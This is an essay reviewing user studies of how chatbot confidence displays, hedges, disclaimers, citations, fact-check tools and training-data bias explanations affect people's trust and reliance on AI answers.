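Users may not read a confidence figure as the chance that the answer is right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-part study of confidence displays for chatbots, the largest discussed here so far. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

They began by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all regular users of AI, and showing them mock-ups of a chat about the side effects of a medicine. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they understood the word in several ways:

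- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer.

These readings call for different behaviour. Someone who takes 85% as the chance that the answer is right expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Someone who takes it as the share of the answer that is right expects the main point to hold and a detail or two to be off. Someone who takes it as a sign that the system has already verified the answer sees no reason to check it. One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another planned to use the same display to decide how much research to do himself. Several people switched between meanings during one interview.

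Most of the eight young people preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Others objected that a percentage is vague unless someone explains what it measures and how the system calculated it, which seems right given how differently the group interpreted "confidence". Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but their differences show that the word "confidence" alone will not mean the same thing to everyone.

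In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. About four in five had received false or inaccurate information from one in the previous 30 days. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%), law (77%), money (72%) and even everyday matters such as recipes (59%). But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. Only 39 of the 1,000 said they never checked answers and only 14 said they always did, though people may well overstate in a survey how often they check.

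### How much a confidence display changes

For the third part, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults and showed each of them one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. It concerned the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and some of the wrong ones were badly wrong. The plant answer recommended watering every day in direct sunlight, and the drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot came in one of six versions:

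| Display | What accompanied the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence beneath the answer, with a "Learn more" link |
| Confidence bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source label | Icons of sources |
| Sources and confidence language | Icons of sources, with wording that implied wide agreement or advised a second check |

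The researchers assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. In the same analysis, they rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The assigned confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. High confidence also raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones.

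Both gaps are small, at 0.15 of a point. The result is due less to the label's influence than to how poorly people detected errors. They gave answers with an excessive dose or a mistaken formula nearly the same rating as correct ones. If people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, they need some other sign, but they will also have trouble noticing when that sign misleads them.

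The form of the display mattered little. The six versions differed overall in perceived accuracy, but no version scored reliably higher than another after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Confidence labels and source labels earned the most initial trust, both significantly more than percentages, which most interviewees had preferred. People felt best equipped to evaluate the answer when it came with both sources and confidence language. On many measures, however, the displays did no better than an answer shown alone.

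The good results for source labels call for some caution. People with a confidence display saw either high or low confidence, and the low marks probably pulled down the average, whereas the plain source icons had no low version. People also couldn't open a source from a screenshot, so they trusted the icons without being able to read the sources.

Readers trusted drug answers less than plant or physics answers, whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays may also work less well on medical questions, where people say they want them most. Their analysis gives this little support, since the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The drug answers also ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, which may itself have made readers warier.

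On the next screen, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 points if it had and fell by 1.42 points if it had not, and the differences between the six displays disappeared. This is a good sign, since a label should matter little once people know the answer. In practice, though, the first impression matters most, because most users have to act before they know whether the chatbot was right, and many never find out.

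Trust fell most sharply after errors shown with high confidence. Warren and colleagues compare this to algorithm aversion and suggest that a confident error breaks an expectation the display created. One interviewee had said that such an error would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. Some of the extra loss may have occurred because people who saw high confidence started with more trust.

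Participants in this experiment judged a screenshot and did not have to act on the answer. The results measure perceived accuracy and trust, which are poor guides to reliance, so they cannot show whether a low-confidence mark would lead someone to ring a pharmacist before taking the tablets. People with something at stake might look at the mark much more closely, but chatbot users might also notice it less than participants did, because the experiment made participants look at the screen for at least 30 seconds and few users study a label that long. Each person also saw only one conversation, so no one had a chance to learn, for instance, that answers the chatbot marked as 85% certain were right only 60% of the time.

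### When the confidence points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people answer 20 hard logic puzzles, see a simulated AI's advice, and then keep or change each answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles and expressed high, medium or low confidence in words. On eight puzzles, it expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, it did the reverse, and on the other five it expressed medium confidence.

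People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when the AI's stated confidence matched the correctness of its advice, but by only two points when the confidence was reversed. People accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with high confidence, which is overreliance. Underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, was more striking. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, the odds of their rejecting it were about six times the odds of their accepting it. With high confidence, the odds of rejection were only about half the odds of acceptance.

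Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "well-calibrated", but the labels met a much stricter condition than calibration usually requires. A well-calibrated system is still wrong on 15 of every 100 answers it marks as 85% certain. On these eight puzzles, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong. The 20-point gain is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on what a confidence display can add in this task than as the benefit of ordinary calibration. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

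People followed the labels worryingly closely, given that the high and low marks pointed the right way on only eight of the 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. But the first three puzzles contained no wrong or misleading advice, and people got no warning afterwards that the labels had become unreliable.

These findings complicate a recommendation by Warren and colleagues, who think chatbots should lean towards stating too little confidence, because confident errors damage trust so much and because people regard following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice. That may be sound for a question about drug doses. But the puzzle-solvers rejected most of the right answers that came with low confidence, so understatement also does harm, to the user rather than to the chatbot's reputation.

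Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. The idea is that people misread probabilities in fairly regular ways, and a designer can correct for this. If users treat 85% as though it meant 70%, showing them a higher number might bring their behaviour closer to what 85% warrants. But the designer has to know how users will misread the number, and the interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that different people misread it differently. The designer is also knowingly showing users a false figure, and a user who later reads it correctly will rely on the system too much.

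Companies also have a commercial reason to overstate their chatbots' confidence. Participants in the puzzle experiment rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a scale from 1 to 4. Matching the confidence to the advice's accuracy raised the average rating only from 2.09 to 2.21, whereas advice given with high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice given with low confidence 1.87. A company that tuned its chatbot to such ratings would raise them more by making it sound sure than by having it express uncertainty accurately.

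### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers sometimes began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less, felt less confident in it and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from reduced overreliance, though people still followed some of the wrong answers.

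Kim and colleagues added hedges to answers at random, so the hedges could not have helped by flagging errors. They seem to have helped by making people more careful in general, on questions where people could also consult linked sources. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more. A company that added "I'm not sure" to answers at random would mislead its users, who would probably stop noticing the hedges.

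Most answers contain several claims, and a single hedge or score does not show which of them is in doubt. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study suggested highlighting the parts users should check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI got wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and a second saw one bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

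None of the displays made people more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without any display, 65% with either the shading or the diagram, and 62% with the bar, and the differences were not statistically significant. The displays did change behaviour, though not always in the direction a designer would want:

- With shaded words, people agreed with the AI on 73% of questions, compared with 67% without any display, and there was no sign that the increase was limited to right answers.
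- With the diagram, people did not agree more often, but they were less likely to open the AI's links or search the web.
- With the single bar, people became less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed or checked.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram replaced outside checking because people felt they had already examined the reasoning. The shading may have reassured people about the words it left unmarked. If so, the reassurance was misplaced, because the shading came from word probabilities. A model may assign similar probabilities to "physician" and "doctor" but a very high probability to the wrong dose, and the shading would then mark the harmless word and leave the dose unmarked.

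These results look worse for uncertainty displays than those of Kim and colleagues, even though the two experiments used similar questions. One difference is that Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4o mini's real scores, which were often overconfident. Their participants were also wary from the start. Many in the group without a display checked the answers because they had seen AI errors before, so a warning could add less. Some may have been unable to work out the right answers. One participant who reported searching carefully and being very confident in the results got half the questions wrong.

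### Warnings that appear on every answer

Scoring individual answers is difficult, so chatbot companies mostly print the same warning under all of them. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning in a randomized trial with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases. After each diagnosis, they read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

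The title claims a little more than the trial can establish. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. The statistical uncertainty was also wide enough to allow for a substantial effect in either direction. Since the cases had no clearly correct diagnosis, the trial could not show whether the students who changed their minds were right to do so. The trial is good evidence that the warning has little effect on people who are already sceptical, but weaker evidence about people who believe whatever the chatbot tells them.

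Familiarity may weaken the disclaimer further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory comparison with warnings in finance and medicine, points out that AI products often repeat the same disclaimer under very different answers. Someone who has seen it under many good recipes has little reason to read it when the answer is about a medication dose.

A fuller general warning does have an effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual brief disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described one risk and gave an example of a health conversation that went wrong. Some versions of the series were specific to health, and some also explained how features of the technology produce the risks. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

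Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the brief disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while the added explanations of how the technology works had no reliable effect. Because everyone in the comparison group saw the brief disclaimer, the experiment shows what the cards add to it but not whether the disclaimer itself has any effect. The people with cards had also just rated the importance of each risk and written reflections, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

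The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. Zhou, Tu and colleagues conclude that reducing trust and helping people to judge are separate tasks. However, their measure cannot fully show whether the cards helped people to judge, because it records how sure people feel and not how well they choose. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most certain about when to rely on them, so a loss of confidence may be an improvement for this group.

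General warnings are always true, and they are cheap for a company to add because they don't require solving the calibration problem. The cards also lowered trust most among the people who knew least. But a warning that is the same for every answer doesn't help the user in the earlier example decide where to use her 20 checks, so she still finds about three of the 15 errors. If the warning makes her more doubtful in general, she will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones.

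A warning tied to the answer could direct her to 12 of the 15, so it is worth pursuing despite the mixed results. But it can also do harm that a general warning cannot. A high confidence figure on a wrong answer leads people to accept it, and once a chatbot marks some answers as doubtful, users may assume the unmarked ones are safe. Even accurate warnings have drawbacks. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

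Much therefore depends on whether the company has tested its confidence figures on the kind of question being asked, and whether it tells users what they mean. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score represents and what it is based on. A chatbot could replace "85% confident" with "In tests on questions about drug doses, 85 of 100 answers like this one were correct." That wording rules out most of their interviewees' interpretations and commits the company to a claim outsiders can test. Zhou, Tu and colleagues would add a next step, such as the name of a better source or the point at which to ask a professional. For the drug question, the chatbot might suggest checking the dose against the leaflet in the box.

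## Giving chatbot users a way to check the answer

A chatbot that advises people to check an answer can also help them do so, for example with links to sources or a button that runs a fact-check. This matters because chatbots still make mistakes. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that they were still getting facts about voting wrong just before the US elections of November 2026. But people may not check much on their own. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 63 people who used chatbots for health information, and only 12 said they cross-checked it, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People also followed chatbot advice less often, so some may have skipped the check because they never meant to act on the answer.

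### False health advice from a friendly assistant

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), asked whether a conversational style makes people believe false information and whether a way to check it helps. They told 477 American adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a list of samples, and its reply included false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

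Half of the design concerned the assistant's style. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing, while the plainer version did none of this.

The other half concerned checking. Each person got one of four versions:

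- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence backed the answer
- a button that people had to click before they could go on.

People found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational assistant, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a news report from Penn State University, where Sundar works. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and do not understand feelings. The conversational style weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. The style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

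The effect of style is better established than this explanation. The researchers varied the style but only measured the beliefs, so the link between belief and trust is a correlation. In an earlier conference summary of the same experiment, Liao and Sundar explained the effect differently, saying that a conversational chatbot makes users feel more as if another person is present.

A second experiment supports the idea that a chatbot's manner affects whether people accept its answers, though less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six hard factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with this warm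 chatbot as with a neutral one. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more with whatever the chatbot says. Warmth did not reliably change how many questions people got right.

The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had almost no effect on trust. Some people probably overlooked it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of the people who read a nutrition text labelled as AI-written reported that it had mentioned a source. The icon also gave people who noticed it nothing to act on, much like the standard disclaimer that had little effect on medical students. Век instead describes the icon as a check button that did not work, but either way people could not use it to find out whether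 the claim about ginger was true.

### Whether clicking causes doubt

Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. The check may have changed their minds. But of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 did, and they may well have been the ones who already doubted the assistant.

The required check avoids this problem. People were randomly assigned to it, so that group should have contained no more doubters than the others. If its members trusted the assistant less than people who had no button, the check must have caused the difference. However, McVerry reports that trust fell among people who clicked without saying by how much or separating those who had to click from those who chose to. A required check might also lower trust merely by hinting that something is wrong, although the failure of the icon suggests that a hint has little effect.

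People who doubt chatbots do seem to check more when they have a choice. Yazan and colleagues let participants look anywhere for help and recorded the web pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 never did. People who expressed more trust in chatbots were less likely to visit such sites. But the researchers asked about trust only at the end, when a check that exposed an error could already have lowered it, so cause and effect may run both ways here too.

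Liao and Sundar tested only false answers. Their experiment therefore shows that checking can reduce misplaced trust, but not that it helps people tell correct answers from false ones. A button that made people doubt every answer would have produced the same result. To find out whether checking improves judgement, researchers also have to test it on correct answers.

### How citations and fact-checks work

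A chatbot that cites sources usually finds them by searching the web, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more searches.
2. It selects passages from the results that seem relevant.
3. The language model receives the passages along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and attaches links to pages it was given.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, list ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot among the products that offer clickable sources. In June 2024, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, which gave sources in only 17 of 48 tasks before the researchers suggested asking for them.

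A built-in fact-check splits a chatbot's finished answer into claims, searches for each one and marks whether the results agree with it. Google added a button of this kind to its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in 2023. It highlighted statements in green if a search found similar content on the web, and in orange if the search found different content or nothing relevant. A statement highlighted in green could still be false, because the similar content could be wrong too.

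A model that writes a reference without searching for sources may invent it. Kim and colleagues cite a case study in which ChatGPT made up medical sources, and Yazan and colleagues had to regenerate some of their chatbot's answers because the links did not work. An audit of five chatbots in February 2025 found their medical references poor and incomplete, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Anyone who clicks on a dead link will notice the problem, but people who only glance at the links may trust the answer more because of them.

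A link may also lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. For example, an answer about a child's dose might link to a page that covers only adults. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Users can catch this error only by reading the page and comparing it with the answer.

Even a page that supports a chatbot's claim may be a bad source. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026). A parent who follows such a link will find that the clinic's page supports what the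 chatbot told her.

### When the second check repeats the mistake

A check is most useful if it draws on different evidence from the original answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes fake papers about an invented medical condition, one of which included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were telling users the condition was real. A fact-check that searched the web could find the same papers and confirm the answer. Many of the models have changed since, but any system that relies on web pages has this weakness.

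Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results were misleading. One was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No firm had, but several pages described something similar, and chatbots usually gave a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who searched were likely to see the same error again. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who visited fewer.

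Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, which they present as a benefit of asking a second AI. The benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right; when it was wrong, consulting other AI tools had no reliable effect on accuracy. Asking a second AI thus mostly reassured people about correct answers, which reduces underreliance but does not catch errors. This fits the evidence that different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

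Searching the web is not always a better check. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

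Users may not allow for these weaknesses. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which 291 participants trusted AI fact-checkers about as much as human ones. But they thought humans were better at comparing evidence from several sources, which is the most important part of fact-checking when the first source a search finds is a fake paper.

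### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested sources on both right and wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of supporting details, some included three links, some included both and some included neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere, and they never learned which answers were right.

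| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right ones by six. The six-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but sources clearly affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently. This difference is better evidence of improved judgement than a general fall in trust would be.

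Which version works best depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% of questions right with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. Sources alone would lead to more correct answers only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. Someone who copied every answer from the 90% accurate AI would do better than both groups, just as copying every answer would have helped the person in the worked example.

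Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

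People opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Most people who opened a source therefore still accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Some may have skimmed the page or failed to find the fact they needed.

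These data also help to show whether clicking causes doubt. People opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so they had apparently not spotted the errors beforehand. People who clicked rated the AI's justification of its answer lower than people who did not, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that people learned something from the sources, since the two gaps should have been similar if clicking had only attracted doubters.

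### Whether checking is worth the time

People use chatbots to save time, and checking an answer takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. They got 60% of questions right when they opened a source and 49% when they did not. If opening the source caused the whole difference, 100 checks would take about 100 extra minutes and produce 11 more right answers, or one for every nine minutes of checking. That is worth the time for a drug dose but not for trivia, as the cost-benefit account of overreliance would predict.

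A one-minute check does not cancel the benefit of a chatbot that has saved the user 20 minutes of searching, but it does if the user could have looked up the answer in a minute. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of statements in conversations where people look for information contain a claim worth checking, so verifying everything in a long answer could take as long as doing the research oneself.

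A larger problem is that people do not focus their checking on the answers that need it. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split and detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. Habitual checkers spend much of their time confirming correct answers, while people who never check miss every error that a source would have revealed. Fewer people may check in everyday use, since Yazan's participants knew that the researchers were recording their browsing and had a search button below each answer.

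Designers could therefore require the check only for claims that would do serious harm if wrong. A health chatbot could make users open the evidence before it recommends replacing chemotherapy with ginger, but not before it suggests ginger tea for a cold. The system would have to recognize which claims are dangerous, which is easier than knowing whether they are true. The evidence also should not come from a clinic that sells the treatment.

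## Showing users bias in what the system learned from

Algorithmic bias means systematically worse or less fair results for some groups of people than for others. Users can look up a single doubtful claim, such as a chatbot's claim about ginger and cancer, but bias is harder to check because it shows only across many outputs. It often begins in the training data, the examples a system learns from, so several researchers have tried showing that data to users.

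### How uneven data produces uneven errors

Suppose developers train a system to tell happy faces from sad ones with 1,000 labelled photographs, 900 of people from group A and 100 of people from group B. Training adjusts the system to make as few errors as possible over the whole set. In this simplified example, the system can learn one of two rules.

| | Lopsided rule | Even rule |
|---|---|---|
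| Error rate for group A | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate for group B | 30% | 10% |
| Errors on 900 A and 100 B photographs | 45 + 30 = 75 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| Errors on 500 photographs of each group | 25 + 150 = 175 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

Training on the uneven data favours the lopsided rule, because a high error rate on a small group adds few errors to the total. Training on 500 photographs of each group favours the even rule instead. Developers who tested the lopsided rule on the original mix of people could truthfully call it 92.5% accurate, although its error rate is six times as high for group B as for group A.

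Real classifiers behave similarly. According to the 2021 conference talk *Racial Bias in Automated Face Classification Models*, models trained mostly on white faces classified other faces poorly, while models trained on racially diverse faces did not.

A system can treat groups unequally even when its training data contains the same number of people from each. If the data contains 500 happy white people and 500 sad Black people, the system can classify every training photograph correctly from skin colour alone, and will then label a smiling Black person as sad. Counting the faces or checking the labels would not reveal this, because the groups are the same size and every label is correct.

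A user can rarely detect any of this from a single output. A person from group B who submits a photograph to the lopsided rule gets the right answer 70% of the time. If she gets a wrong one, she can't tell whether the system is biased or just made a mistake, because it makes mistakes on group A too. With 20 photographs from each group, she could expect about one error for A and six for B, but most people submit only photographs of themselves.

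A single output from an image generator may not be an error, even if the generator is biased. A picture of a male doctor is a reasonable response to a request for "a doctor", and the bias becomes visible only across many pictures, when nearly all the doctors are men.

### Whether people notice skewed data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) gave users a description of a system's training data and concluded that such a description could help them assess fairness. They began with interviews, which Anik summarizes in *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?* All 17 interviewees were interested in knowing more about the data, and nine had not known that machine learning systems could have fairness problems.

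Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and Eunchae Jang tested whether people could spot a problem by looking at the data. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), they ran three online experiments with a total of 769 people, who saw sample training photographs from a prototype that supposedly recognized facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes what the researchers varied:

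- In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black.
- In the second, some participants saw data that left out a racial group, such as a set with only white faces.
- The third compared five sets: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

The first two samples were mostly white, and the third had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

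When asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most people reported no bias. In one comparison, people judged a set of happy white and unhappy Black faces no more biased than a balanced set, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have noticed negative portrayals of their own group more than imbalance in general. A system that learned only from white faces could also work badly on Black faces.

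Sundar concludes that people failed to see the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Some may have seen it but not realized what the system would learn from it. Participants were asked how the system treats people, so one who noticed that every happy face was white could still have answered that it treats everyone equally. Lima et al. (2025) similarly argue that people can recognize that an algorithm repeats past injustice only if they know that it learns from past human decisions. If people notice the pattern but don't infer its effect, a designer could state the effect in a sentence such as "This system has seen no happy Black faces and may mistake them for sad ones."

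People noticed when the prototype classified white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly. "Bias in performance is very, very persuasive," Chen told Penn State, adding that people who saw that bias ignored the training data.

### Whether good data wins too much trust

If people judge training data poorly, a company might win their trust in a system that works badly by showing them attractive data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested this with 430 people, about 80% of them white. Participants visited the website of a fictional "Emotion Reader AI" and saw a sample of its labelled photographs. Half the participants saw only correct labels, while the rest saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong.

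The researchers also varied who did the labelling. Some participants watched a video of another person labelling photographs, some saw a labelling tool they could not use, and the rest labelled three faces themselves. These differences did not affect how credible participants found the data. One group could skip the labelling, but nearly everyone in it thought the task was compulsory and nobody skipped it, so the experiment could not compare voluntary with compulsory labelling.

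Finally, some participants saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. It got either all four right or only the two white ones. The table gives estimated trust in the system's competence and reliability, out of 7, for people who found the training data more or less credible.

| What people saw the system do | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
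| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Classify only the white faces correctly | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Credible data raised this kind of trust considerably when people had not seen the system work, but made almost no difference once they had seen biased results, which counts against the objection. However, even people who had seen biased results reported more emotional connection with the system and more willingness to act on its judgements when the data seemed credible. Among them, accurate labels raised willingness by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points by making the data seem more credible, which Chen and Sundar call overtrust.

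"Overtrust" may be too strong a word. Willingness to act averaged only 3.06 out of 7 across the experiment, and participants gave that rating in a questionnaire without having to rely on the system. The link between people's opinions of the data and their trust is only a correlation. After seeing the system fail on both Black faces and neither white one, people rated its racial bias at 4.07 out of 7 on average, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that some participants may have seen the two mistakes as a one-off.

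*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), another experiment by Chen and Sundar, supports the objection more strongly. The study, with 597 people, varied whether the interface showed racial diversity in the training data, whether it showed diversity among the people who labelled the data, whether the system's results were biased, and whether the interface invited feedback. Showing either kind of diversity led people to expect more fairness, and this expectation was associated with higher trust. Elsewhere, Chen and Sundar mention an earlier finding that people who expected a system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing biased results.

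People who were invited to give feedback felt more in control, and feeling more in control was associated with more willingness to act on the system's judgements. But when the system showed no bias, white participants found it less usable if they were invited to give feedback. A summary by Chen also reports that the invitation made people less willing to act on the system's judgements when no bias was visible. One explanation is that being asked for corrections suggests something needs correcting. The findings on control and willingness to act are compatible, because a greater sense of control could raise trust while the extra work or suspicion lowers it by more.

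A display of diversity can therefore lead users to trust a system before it has done anything to deserve it. The 2025 experiments suggest that few users would notice a skewed training set by looking at it. Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, call for research on such side effects.

Since people respond strongly to biased results, designers could show them the system's error rates for each group, measured on a large test. A few examples could mislead them in either direction. Given two people from each group, the lopsided rule in the worked example would classify all four correctly about 44% of the time, so a company could easily find four faces that make the rule look fair. The even rule would misclassify both people from group B and neither from group A just under 1% of the time, which would make a fair system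 look biased.

### Showing a pattern across many images

Image generators have no error rate for "a doctor", but designers can still show users a large number of outputs at once. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, did this with composite portraits from an image generator called Stable Diffusion XL. Their method has three steps:

1. The generator produces many pictures from a short prompt such as "a judge" or "a felon".
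2. Software discards faces turned to the side or tilted too far, then lines up the eyes in the rest.
3. For each point in the picture, the software takes the median colour across all the faces, which produces a single blended portrait.

Software that predicts gender classified only six of the 40 portraits as women. Four of the five women in the occupational portraits had stereotypically female jobs, including nurse and receptionist. On average, portraits of criminals and marginalized people, such as refugees, had darker skin, and those of white-collar workers had lighter skin.

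In an experiment with 291 Americans, one group saw the portraits and another saw similar information in a table. Both groups detected the gender and skin-tone bias, and their trust in AI output fell by about the same amount. People spent less time on the portraits (an average of 56 seconds, compared with 83 for the table) but did not seem to learn more from them.

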